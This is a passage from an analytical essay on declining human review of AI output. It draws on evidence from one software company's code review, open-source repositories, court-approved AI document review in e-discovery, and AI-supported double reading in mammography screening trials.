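| Automated review (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before and commented on about two thirds more. Coverage still fell by 21 percentage points because the company's unreviewed output grew ninefold.

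Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, and nobody recorded how long reviewers spent. But reviewers who had twice the load and commented no more often were probably spending less time on each change, as Naito's patent examiners did when they had fewer hours per application.

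Delays also grew. Before the surge, 90% of merged pull requests with a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the equivalent time peaked near 66 hours in 2025, then fell because more of them bypassed the slow queue. Towards the end of the period, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

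When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, AI-authored pull requests were as likely as others to get a human review. After the mandate, the AI-authored ones took about 20 per cent longer to go from the first human review to a merge. The company was therefore reducing review of all its code, whether people or AI had written it.

### What merge and revert rates miss

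The share of pull requests that the company merged gradually fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly. AI-authored changes were no more likely to lead to a bug fix by the same author within two weeks than to a new feature, which suggests that authors did more work afterwards, but not repairs in particular.

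This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence about whether the lost review was worth having. The merge rate depends on a check that has become easier to pass. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and chooses to undo that change rather than repair it. Undiscovered security holes don't raise the revert rate, nor does code that works today but will be hard to modify next year. Fast growth in volume can also hold the rate down for a while, because new pull requests are counted immediately and reverts come later. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests, so total harm also rose if each bad change does as much harm as before.

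The revert rate could be flat because the missing reviews would rarely have caught anything, or because the faults they would have caught take a year to surface. The break-even test requires the number of errors that human reviewers would have caught and the loss from each, but He and colleagues had no defect or incident records from which to estimate either.

Code review also has purposes other than catching errors. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites 2013 research by Bacchelli and Bird, which found that reviewing also spreads knowledge through a team, keeps its members aware of each other's work and produces alternative solutions. Teams would lose these benefits if no person read the code, and merge and revert rates would not measure that loss.

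### Review in open-source projects

A company unusually enthusiastic about AI may not be typical. Open-source projects allow a wider comparison because their code and review records are public. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined 2,135 repositories (each holding the code for a project) belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents were writing much code, with the nine months to June 2026. The share of merged pull requests with a human review stayed at about 80 per cent where they found no trace of AI. Where they found a trace, the share was typically lower, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

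The gap disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests. In June 2026, for example, the review rate was 71 per cent for AI code and 79 per cent for other code when every pull request counted equally. With the contributor weighting, both were 78 per cent. A few repositories that merge a lot of AI code with little review can pull down the rate per pull request, whereas the contributor-weighted rate is closer to a typical contributor's experience. So most teams seem to review AI code about as often as other code, which agrees with what He and colleagues found inside one company.

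Bodkin and colleagues separately examined 42 high-volume accounts, each of which had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Human review of their work fell from around half of pull requests in early 2024 to 20 per cent in June 2026, while their share of all merged pull requests rose from 5 to 15 per cent. Some of this decline in review reflects new repositories entering the data. Among repositories active throughout, the review rate in June 2026 was 44 per cent. The researchers selected these accounts by volume alone and did not check whether AI wrote their code, so the finding links low review coverage only to high volume.

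Even where coverage held steady, reviewers made fewer comments per line. Comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell to 46 per cent of their early 2024 level for code without a trace of AI, and to 36 per cent for AI code. Multiplying these rates by the amount of reviewed code, excluding high-volume accounts, gives roughly 18,000 comments a month in early 2024 and 37,000 in June 2026. The number of comments doubled while the amount of reviewed code grew nearly fivefold, partly because the later data include more repositories. AI tends to write longer code, and a longer version of the same change may not need more comments, so attention probably fell less than the comment rate did.

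Human review is much rarer in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), which considers only pull requests written by AI agents in popular repositories. Of about 33,600, 84 per cent had no recorded review or were reviewed only by other agents. The share that no person checked may be lower, because maintainers can read a change without leaving a record. The other 16 per cent had a recorded human review, compared with about 70 per cent of AI code in the repositories that Bodkin and colleagues studied. Their figures cover only merged pull requests at prominent AI organisations, including ones that a person wrote with some help from AI.

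### From written code to released software

If human work limits how much code gets released, output should grow less at each step between writing code and releasing a program. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this with records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools recorded 180 per cent more commits, which are saved sets of changes, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and made only 30 per cent more releases.

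Their explanation is that each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, and that the two are poor substitutes. If output at one stage is multiplied by *A* and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by:

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how heavily a stage depends on the one before, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. The values that best fit the data are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which make ρ equal to −3. Doubling the code that reaches a stage then raises that stage's output by 43 per cent, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 59 per cent.

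This fits the idea that reviewers are a bottleneck, but it does not isolate review, because the human effort in the model also includes design, testing and deciding what to publish. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and estimated its two parameters from the effects of an early autocomplete tool. The model also assumes that AI output is worthless until a person has reviewed it, so a firm in the model can never gain by skipping review. But the company He and colleagues studied skipped review for about a third of its pull requests, and its merged output doubled.

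It is also unclear whether users want the extra software. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. New apps may take time to find an audience, and app stores do not cover software that businesses write for themselves. But if much of the additional code is worth little, a review process that holds some of it back does less harm than the number of delayed pull requests suggests.

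### Automated review as a substitute

The strongest argument for dropping human code review applies whatever the volume of code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that as AI agents scan every change and get better at catching defects, fewer remain for a person to find, while a human review takes as long as ever. At some point another human comment is no longer worth its cost, and the paper argues that software has already passed that point.

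The reasoning is sound and matches the insurance example with a second AI system. Whether software has passed the crossover depends on how many serious defects get past the agents and how many of those a person would catch. As He and colleagues point out, researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated reviewers. The argument is also only about defects, so it leaves out the knowledge people gain by reading each other's code.

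The effect of automated review on human review is clearer. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, analysed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. When an AI agent started the review or several agents took part, the agents took over the inspection in 75 to 95 per cent of cases, and the person then added one short comment. In one example, an agent summarised a bug fix and the human reviewer replied, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." The project merged the change. A count of human reviews would include this one, although the person had apparently relied on the summary.

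In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, the time from submission to decision fell by 2.5 days per thousand lines of code, from 8.5. In projects that moved quickly to AI agents, it fell by 4.5 days, from 10.4. The remaining projects, which had relied heavily on simpler AI reviewers from early on, did not get faster. Measuring time per line of code somewhat overstates AI's benefit, because agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes.

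Zhong and colleagues found no matching improvement in quality. They counted warning signs such as very large changes, missing explanations and long delays. At least one sign appeared in 69 to 76 per cent of pull requests that only people reviewed, and in 78 to 94 per cent of those involving AI. Most of the difference came from one sign, an author relying on the same reviewer for at least half of their pull requests, which happens automatically when a project sends everything to one AI reviewer. The sign is a reasonable warning about narrow feedback, but it does not show that AI reviewers miss more bugs.

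Automated review also costs money, and the total grows with the number of changes. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation of teams that mix people and AI, assumes that an agent's review of a change costs about as much as an agent's bug fix, because both require it to analyse the code, and that a security audit costs ten times as much. These figures are assumptions, not measurements, but they suggest that replacing human reviewers with agents moves part of the cost of review to the AI budget.

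Bodkin and colleagues propose a check on human understanding whose cost need not grow with the volume of work. Independent auditors would pick pieces of work at random at an AI company and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If those people did not understand a quarter of the work, 17 audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, however many pieces of work there were. If they did not understand 5 per cent of it, the same chance would require 90 audits. Nobody has yet piloted the scheme. It could reveal a general loss of understanding but would not catch individual bugs, so it could replace only one of the functions of code review.

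### Review's share of the cost

He and colleagues measured how many pull requests each reviewer handled, but not the hours this took or what the reviewers earned. They also report that monthly spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Output per developer grew by a factor of about 1.7 over the same months, so spending on the tool rose from roughly $1.60 to $19 per pull request.

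To estimate the review share roughly, suppose that a developer costs $100 an hour and works 160 hours a month, for a total of $16,000. *The End of Code Review* gives a figure of 10 to 15 per cent for the share of working hours that developers at large organisations spend on review. Suppose that this held at the company in July 2025, so that each developer spent 16 to 24 hours a month on review. For April 2026, the table shows two cases, one in which developers spent the same hours on review as in July and one in which they spent twice as many. Doubling the hours would have given each pull request slightly more time than in July.

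| Per developer per month | July 2025 | April 2026, same review hours | April 2026, twice the review hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | $42 | $856 | $856 |
| Human review | $1,600–2,400 | $1,600–2,400 | $3,200–4,800 |
| Developer's other time | $13,600–14,400 | $13,600–14,400 | $11,200–12,800 |
| Review as a share of review and Claude Code | 97–98% | 65–74% | 79–85% |
| Review as a share of everything | 10–15% | 9–14% | 19–28% |

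The last row is the review share as defined earlier, which counts developers' other time as an AI-side cost. Developers still spend most of their time specifying, directing and correcting the work. The result depends much more on review hours, which nobody measured, than on the assumed hourly cost, which hardly affects it. The estimate leaves out Cursor, the company's other AI coding tool, for which He and colleagues had no dollar figures.

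On either assumption, the company differs from the worked example, in which review climbs towards 100 per cent of the cost. Its AI spending per pull request rose about twelvefold because developers used AI far more, and review fell as a share of combined review and AI spending. Review coverage still dropped, and falling AI costs cannot explain that, at least at this company.

### Which pressure the company was under

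Of the three pressures, the budget looks the least important here. The company let spending on one tool rise twentyfold, so it probably wasn't skipping reviews to save money. There is no direct evidence of pressure from rivals either. He and colleagues mention that Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of its staff and that Coinbase fired engineers who would not adopt it. The company may have felt that it had to move as fast as others. But its customers buy a support platform and probably don't know how much of the code a person has read.

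The third pressure, from work that review prevents, fits best. The company had run into the capacity limit that Naito describes. With 3.1 times the submissions and 1.5 times the reviewers, the average human time per pull request had to fall by about half unless each reviewer worked more hours or the queue grew. The target excluded pull requests still in the queue and did not penalise missed defects.

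The same people write and review the code, so a version of Baumol's mechanism also operates inside the firm. Once AI has doubled what a developer can produce, each hour spent reviewing means giving up twice as many pull requests, even if nobody's pay has changed. Under the table's assumptions, doubling review hours would have taken another $1,600 to $2,400 of each developer's time a month, or two to three times the spending on Claude Code.

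That cost would have been much lower if developers had kept to 21 pull requests a month. AI would have cut the time they spent writing code and left them more time to review, unless the company had used the saving to employ fewer developers. The timing also points to volume as the cause, since delays grew through 2025 and eased in 2026 as coverage fell.

The company would probably have cut some human review even at constant volume, but a fall of 21 percentage points seems unlikely. Automated review overtook human review within months of the mandate, well before output had doubled, so the company would probably have introduced it anyway. It might then have stopped asking people to check routine changes. Growth in volume also doesn't always reduce coverage. The AI organisations' open-source projects mostly kept theirs near 80 per cent, though comments became sparser. A company that introduced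 automated reviewers while its output stayed level would provide a cleaner test.

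## Legal documents: a review share that fell

Before a US lawsuit reaches trial, each side can demand documents from the other. This stage is called discovery, or e-discovery when the documents are electronic, as most now are. E-discovery offers a longer record than software does, because courts began accepting machine help with document review in 2012. Review then made up nearly three quarters of the cost. Its share has since fallen, whereas in the worked example it rises towards 100 per cent.

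The work has three stages. In collection, a company that has received a demand finds the places where relevant files might be, such as email accounts and phones, and copies them. In processing, software reduces the volume and converts what remains into a form that is easier to examine. In review, somebody decides whether each document is responsive, meaning that it falls within what the other side asked for, and whether the company may withhold it as confidential or privileged. (Privilege protects communications between clients and their lawyers.)

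Document review is human review of an AI decision only when software makes the first decision and lawyers check it. In traditional review, lawyers read documents that no software has classified.

### The cost breakdown in 2012

The starting figure is 73 per cent, the share of the cost that review typically took in *Where the Money Goes* (2012), a study by the nonprofit research institution RAND. Processing took 19 per cent and collection 8 per cent. Outside law firms received about 70 per cent of the money. Eight very large companies, three of them in drugs, biotechnology or medical devices, supplied the cost data for 57 lawsuits and regulatory investigations. RAND warned that neither the companies nor the cases were a representative sample.

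Review accounted for at least 70 per cent of the cost in more than half of the cases, and RAND called it "an obvious target" for savings. RAND set a goal of cutting review spending by three quarters, to about the amount spent on processing, and admitted that the number was arbitrary. Meeting the goal would have reduced the total cost by 55 per cent, and review would still have made up 40 per cent of the remaining cost.

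RAND therefore did what the cost-disease argument predicts and singled out review because of its share of costs, although RAND was advising litigants and had no budget of its own to balance. It also thought some document collections had become too large for people to examine thoroughly in the time a lawsuit allows.

### Why human reading looked expensive for good

RAND expected little relief because, it argued, neither reviewers' hourly cost nor the time they spent on each document could fall much further. This amounts to a cost-disease argument, although RAND did not use the term.

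Companies had already moved work from law firms to temporary lawyers, whose rates in large American reviews "may well have bottomed out". Lawyers in India and the Philippines would work for less, but sending documents abroad raised problems of security, supervision and privilege. In Baumol's model, pay rises with the wider economy, but RAND's argument relied only on the weaker claim that pay had stopped falling.

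The fastest rate RAND found claimed for review without software that grouped similar documents was 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. A trained speed reader can skim about 1,000 words a minute and understand about half of them. At that speed, a reviewer could skim 600 words in 36 seconds, roughly a page and a half, with no time left to open the document or think about it. Vendors of grouping software advertised 200, 300 or even 500 documents an hour. RAND doubted that most large cases could reach such rates, because a reviewer would have to apply one decision to dozens or hundreds of documents at a time.

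These limits set a minimum cost for review. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Can A $100/Hr Law Firm Staff Reviewer Compete With A $25/Hr Contractor?* (2012) gives an idea of the rates lawyers were comparing at the time. At 100 documents an hour, the contractor costs 25 cents a document and the law firm's reviewer costs a dollar. Either would need 30,000 hours to review three million documents.

### How far the human readers agreed

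Human review was also less reliable than one would expect for its price. In *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?*, Barnett and Godjevac analysed a trial in which seven teams of lawyers judged the same 28,209 documents. A company had set up the trial to choose between five review providers by comparing their decisions with a law firm's. When this comparison didn't produce a winner, the company brought in a second law firm. Each team had about three hours of training on the case and the same written instructions.

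The teams judged documents in families, such as an email with its attachments. The strictest team marked 23 per cent of the families as responsive and the most generous marked 54 per cent. All seven agreed on only 43 per cent of the families, mostly ones they marked as not responsive. The company concluded that neither law firm's decisions were accurate enough to serve as the standard, and it never determined which team did best.

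Full agreement among seven teams is hard to reach. If each team had marked families at random at its own rate, all seven would have agreed on about 3 per cent of them. Barnett and Godjevac calculated that the teams' rates differed too much for agreement to exceed 69 per cent. So the teams were far from guessing, but a company's choice of team could still more than double the number of documents it handed over. Barnett and Godjevac worked for Autonomy, which had an e-discovery business, and they recommended more use of software.

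The cause of the disagreement affects what people should do once software is available. RAND blamed human error in applying the criteria. Barnett and Godjevac put more weight on ambiguous documents, and proposed that computers review the clear ones and people review the rest. A second reader with more time would catch many of the mistakes if RAND is right, but may only add another opinion if the documents are ambiguous.

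Because human reviewers were this inconsistent, RAND could recommend that people read fewer documents without conceding that quality would fall. The few studies available in 2012 suggested that software found at least as many relevant documents as people did and was about as inconsistent.

### Predictive coding

RAND had in mind predictive coding, software that ranks documents by their resemblance to examples that lawyers have judged. Lawyers first mark each document in a sample as responsive or not. The software uses those decisions to score every other document. The lawyers then judge more samples, and the software adjusts the scores until they settle. After that, lawyers read only the documents with high scores, mainly to confirm that they are responsive and to look for privileged material. In one study that RAND cited, this would have saved about 80 per cent of lawyers' review hours,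 not counting the software vendor's fee.

None of RAND's eight companies was using the method. Few lawyers wanted to be the first to defend it before a judge, and outside law firms stood to lose income if clients adopted it. Those same firms advised clients on whether to cut the cost of review, which was a large share of the clients' budgets.

A court first approved the use of predictive coding in February 2012, after RAND had finished its research, in a sex discrimination case against the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary, MSL. The two sides had agreed to use the software but disagreed about how. The magistrate judge, Andrew Peck, had already argued for using such software in a magazine article. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*, Peck (2012) held that reading every one of the more than three million emails was "simply too expensive".

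MSL proposed to review and hand over only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at an estimated $5 each, or $200,000 in total. Reviewing all three million at that price would have cost $15 million. Peck rejected the limit because nobody yet knew how many relevant documents ranked below it. The court let MSL replace most of the human reading with software, but the stopping point would depend on the software's results as well as on cost.

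The plan kept several human checks. Senior lawyers judged a random sample of 2,399 documents and about 4,000 more that came from the plaintiffs' search terms. They would then examine at least 500 in each of seven training rounds, and finally a random sample of 2,399 from the documents the software had rejected. These checks add up to a little over 12,000 documents, or 0.4 per cent of the collection, not counting any review of the documents to be handed over. MSL also agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document used in these checks, including those its lawyers had marked as irrelevant.

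Three years later, Peck (2015), in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al*, described it as settled law that courts would permit the method when the party producing the documents wanted it. He added that courts should not hold the software to a higher standard than human reading. The parties' agreement in that case includes the formula for the size of a random sample:

n = X²NP(1 − P) / [E²(N − 1) + X²P(1 − P)]

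*N* is the number of documents, *P* the expected proportion that are responsive (0.5 if unknown), *E* the margin of error and *X* a constant set by the confidence level, 1.96 for 95 per cent. With a margin of two percentage points, the formula gives:

| Documents in the collection | Sample that people read | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,936 | 19% |
| 100,000 | 2,345 | 2.3% |
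| 1,000,000 | 2,395 | 0.24% |
| 3,000,000 | 2,399 | 0.08% |

Once a collection exceeds about 100,000 documents, the sample needed to check it hardly grows, so a company that checks a sample can make decisions on many times more documents with almost no increase in its review bill. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues proposed for AI companies depend on the same statistics.

A sample measures how often the software is wrong, but it is a poor way to find a particular mistake. If the three million emails included 1,000 important ones that the software had wrongly rejected, a sample of 2,399 would miss all of them about 45 per cent of the time. Any given email would have about a 1 in 1,250 chance of being in the sample. Lawyers care a great deal about single emails, and RAND identified doubt about whether the software would flag the "smoking guns" as one barrier to adoption.

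The table also helps explain why volume affects who adopts the method. In a Delaware case that Peck described in 2015, a judge urged both sides to use predictive coding. The defendant agreed, but the plaintiff did not because it had too few documents for the savings to be worthwhile. Both sides presumably faced similar prices for lawyers and software, so the gap between those prices cannot explain their different choices. Training and checking the software requires reviewing thousands of documents whatever the size of the case, so a party with 10,000 documents has little to gain over reading them all.

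### Generative AI and the price of a document

Generative AI can judge documents from written instructions, which may make it worthwhile in smaller cases. DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) describes *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in the summer of 2026, as the first federal ruling to let generative AI make the final decision on responsiveness. The plaintiffs did not dispute that use of AI but objected to other parts of LinkedIn's process, and the judge rejected all three of their demands. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* notes that the order does not bind other courts.

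ComplexDiscovery's *A Complete Analysis of the Winter 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (2026) is the best source on prices. It covers 53 people in the business, nearly all in the United States, surveyed from December 2025 to February 2026. The prices are respondents' impressions of the market and were not checked against invoices. For AI review, the most common range was $0.11 to $0.50 a document, chosen by about 19 of the 34 people who named a price, while 11 gave a lower price. For human review, the most common answer was $0.50 to $1.00.

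Hourly rates provide a check on the human price. ComplexDiscovery's *The Pricing Pulse* reports on the same survey. Among respondents who knew the rates, most put remote reviewers at $25 an hour or more, and the most common answer was $25 to $40. For on-site reviewers, the most common answer was above $40. The table divides these rates, and the two from 2012, by RAND's upper limit of 100 documents an hour and by a slower 50.

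| Reviewer | Rate per hour | Cost per document at 50 an hour | Cost per document at 100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor, 2012 | $25 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| Law firm reviewer, 2012 | $100 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Remote reviewer, 2026 | $25–40 | $0.50–0.80 | $0.25–0.40 |
| On-site reviewer, 2026 | over $40 | over $0.80 | over $0.40 |

The survey's $0.50 to $1.00 per document fits a reviewer at $40 an hour who reads 40 to 80 documents an hour, so it gives no sign that people now read faster than RAND thought possible. The fastest remote reviewers would cost about as much as AI at the upper end of its price range. AI is usually but not always cheaper. In Robinson's (2026) *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey*, 18 of the 23 respondents who priced both AI and on-site lawyers gave AI the lower price.

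These prices include the vendor's profit and sometimes its quality checks, so the computing may cost much less. They exclude documents the AI cannot handle. About 19 per cent of respondents said such documents go to human reviewers at the standard rate, and 40 per cent did not know how their contracts dealt with them.

With prices this close, using AI saves money only if people read fewer documents. Suppose a company has a million documents, human review costs $0.75 per document, and AI review costs $0.25, or $0.05 after a further fall in price.

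| People read | Total with AI at $0.25 | Human share | Total with AI at $0.05 | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every document | $1,000,000 | 75% | $800,000 | 94% |
| 10 per cent | $325,000 | 23% | $125,000 | 60% |
| A sample of 2,395 | $252,000 | 0.7% | $52,000 | 3.5% |

Without AI the job would cost $750,000, so checking every AI decision at full length costs more than not using AI. In the insurance example, the company could review every decision and still benefit from cheaper AI. Here the AI does the same job as the reviewer, so it is worth buying only if it replaces most of the reading.

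The human share still rises in every row as AI gets cheaper, which fits the cost-disease argument. But in the last row it stays too small to be the first place to look for savings. Senior lawyers cost more than $0.75 a document, but even at $5 a document the sample would cost only about $12,000.

### A falling share of rising spending

ComplexDiscovery's *Market Intelligence* series tracks the three tasks from RAND's 2012 figures to a forecast for 2030. The table adds an estimate for 2019 that ComplexDiscovery published earlier.

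| | 2012 | 2019 | 2025 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 73% | 69% | 62% | 52% |
| Processing | 19% | 19% | 21% | 23% |
| Collection | 8% | 12% | 17% | 25% |
| Worldwide review spending | – | $7.87bn | $12.16bn | $14.60bn |

Only the 2012 column is based on direct cost records, which came from eight companies. The others come from a market model by ComplexDiscovery, which has yet to publish its full method and sources. The model covers worldwide spending on software and services, which may not include everything companies pay law firms, so the 73 and 62 per cent figures don't measure exactly the same costs. ComplexDiscovery has also made inaccurate forecasts before. In 2019 it expected review spending to reach $12.15 billion by 2023, about the level it now gives for 2025.

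On these figures, review spending rose by about 55 per cent between 2019 and 2025, even as its share of the total fell, and will rise another 20 per cent by 2030. The share is forecast to keep falling only because spending on the other tasks, collection and processing, will grow faster. If spending on those tasks stayed at 2025 levels, the same growth in review spending would raise its share to 66 per cent.

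Another article in ComplexDiscovery's *Market Intelligence* series attributes the shift to AI cutting the cost of reviewing a document faster than the amount of data grows. The dollar figures contradict this. Spending is rising, so the number of documents must be growing faster than the cost of reviewing each one falls. If the number of documents grew by 20 per cent a year, for example, spending growth of just under 4 per cent would mean the cost per document fell by about 14 per cent.

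Volume has grown partly because companies now keep relevant material in chat systems, on phones and in records of what employees asked AI tools, which is unrelated to the price of review. But a lower price may also contribute through the rule of proportionality, under which American judges limit demands whose burden outweighs their likely benefit. A request for a million more emails is easier to refuse at $5 a document than at 25 cents. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, so it can't be used to estimate the elasticity of demand.

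The growth in collection resembles Baumol's mechanism more closely than any change in review does. Specialists have to extract data from each new kind of device or system, and AI has not yet saved them much work. In the winter survey, 57 per cent of respondents put the specialists' rate at $250 to $350 an hour, several times a document reviewer's. A company looking for its next large saving might start with what it pays these specialists.

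The series also overstates the share of spending that goes to human reviewers, because it counts software as well as labour. Money that shifts from contract lawyers to AI vendors is still recorded as "review". If software made up a quarter of review spending in 2025 (an illustrative figure), people would account for about 47 per cent of the total instead of 62. The human share is lower than the published share in every year that includes software spending, and it has probably fallen faster.

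### Reading time and the checks that remain

As far as the 2026 prices can show, RAND was right about how fast a person can read a document, but the cost fell because people stopped reading most of the documents. In research that Peck cited in 2012, software-assisted reviews required people to read 1.9 per cent of the documents on average. At 50 documents an hour, that cuts the human time per document decided from 72 seconds to about 1.4. The premise that review time cannot fall therefore holds only for the documents that somebody reads, not for all the documents that need a decision. Whether a forecast should treat review as stagnant depends on whether the client, or the court, is paying for documents to be read or for decisions about them.

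Most courts and clients seem to want the right documents found, just as the insurer only wants errors caught. The same research found that assisted reviews could be more accurate than exhaustive human reading, though not all such methods were equally good. If the result is as good, fewer hours of reading are a gain in productivity as well as a cut to review.

People still instruct the system, sample its decisions and handle documents it cannot process. According to Conventus Law, search terms narrowed the collection in the LinkedIn case, the AI decided which documents were responsive and people checked samples. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) notes that the judge allowed the search terms because the plaintiffs had not challenged them. Search terms can miss more relevant documents than the AI does. In a 1985 experiment that Peck described, searchers who thought they had found at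 least 75 per cent of the relevant documents had found 20 per cent on average. Sampling only the documents the AI read would not reveal what the search terms had missed.

The producing party also has different incentives when deciding whether a document is privileged and whether it is responsive. Handing over a privileged email harms its own case, while missing a responsive one usually harms the other side and may even help the producing party if the email was damaging to it. In the terms of Catalini and colleagues, its budget for verifying responsiveness is small unless a court makes it larger. Companies will therefore probably give up human reading for responsiveness first and keep it longest for privilege. The LinkedIn ruling fits this because it concerned AI's final decisions on responsiveness, but a single ruling is weak evidence.

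The other side has a strong reason to look for missing documents, but it cannot see what it did not receive. The judge in the LinkedIn case required the plaintiffs to identify a fault in what they had received before they could demand the company's quality-control figures. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* notes that other courts have required more disclosure about software-assisted review, and that on 2 July 2026, two days after the LinkedIn order, a court in the same district ordered a party to produce a sample for the other side.

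## Breast screening: fewer human readings of a steady number of images

The volume of work grew in both software and litigation, so neither case shows whether organisations cut human review when volume is steady. Breast screening is a better test because the number of mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) depends mainly on how many women are eligible, how often the programme invites them and how many attend. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that Norway's programme invites about 680,000 women aged 50 to 69 every two years, and that about three quarters attend. That implies about 255,000 examinations a year, close to the 247,000 that radiologists read in 2024. Cheaper reading would not make more women eligible, though a change of policy could. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based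 mammography screening* notes that guidelines have begun to recommend screening for some women in their forties and early seventies too.

In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. If either sees something suspicious, a consensus meeting usually decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. This double reading is older than AI, but once software scores the image and a radiologist can overrule it, the radiologist's reading becomes human review of an AI decision.

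### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on cutting these readings comes from MASAI, a randomised trial at four Swedish screening sites. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 105,934 women whom the trial assigned to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination with a score of 1 to 9, and two read each one with a score of 10. Examinations with a score of 10 made up 7.2 per cent of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were to turn the marks on only after reading the image. The radiologists made the final decision in every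 case.

| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Human readings fell by 44 per cent, while radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers with almost the same number of false positives. A person still looked at every mammogram, so the cut came entirely from reducing human time per image.

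The last three rows come from the trial's final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if that screening was the woman's last. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, whether found at screening or in the interval, that screening caught. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. The trial was designed to show that interval cancers would not rise by more than 20 per cent with AI. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. This is good evidence that dropping most second readings did no serious harm, but it doesn't establish that interval cancers fell.

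Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore have surfaced after the follow-up period or not at all. Screening is meant to find dangerous tumours early, but treating a tumour that would never have caused trouble harms the patient. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the three MASAI reports measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

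MASAI also changed two things at once, by giving radiologists AI support and removing most second readings. The AI support probably explains the extra cancers found. Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study in which two radiologists still read every image and AI support raised detection from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 women. In Germany, where the programme also requires two readers, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. A programme could therefore keep both radiologists and still detect more cancers.

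ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, gives some idea of what the second radiologist would add. The trial covered 55,581 women. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that two radiologists without AI found 250 cancers and one radiologist with AI found 261. Two radiologists with AI found 269. In a programme that already has the software, a second human reading of every image therefore finds about one more cancer per 7,000 women.

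### Routine use in Denmark

The Capital Region of Denmark adopted AI in ordinary screening in November 2021. One radiologist read the mammograms that the system scored as probably normal, and two read the rest with AI support. In May 2022 the region raised the cut-off for single reading from a score of 5 to 7. Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, compared the 60,751 women screened in the 13 months before the region adopted AI with the 58,246 screened in the 11 months after.

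| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human readings per woman | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Women recalled | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| False positives | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| Median time since last screening | 845 days | 993 days |

Readings per woman fell by a third, and false positives fell by about a third. Detection rose by about 18 per cent, but this rise is harder to interpret because the study was not a randomised trial. Women in the later group had gone about 18 per cent longer since their last screening, which gave tumours more time to grow and could account for much of the rise.

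The gap also suggests that the region was short of capacity. Women were supposed to be screened every two years, but they were waiting two years and four months before the change and almost two years and nine months after it. Dividing the number of women screened in each period by the length of the period gives about 147 screenings a day before AI and 174 after, so the volume was not perfectly steady. Daily human readings still fell, from about 294 to 232.

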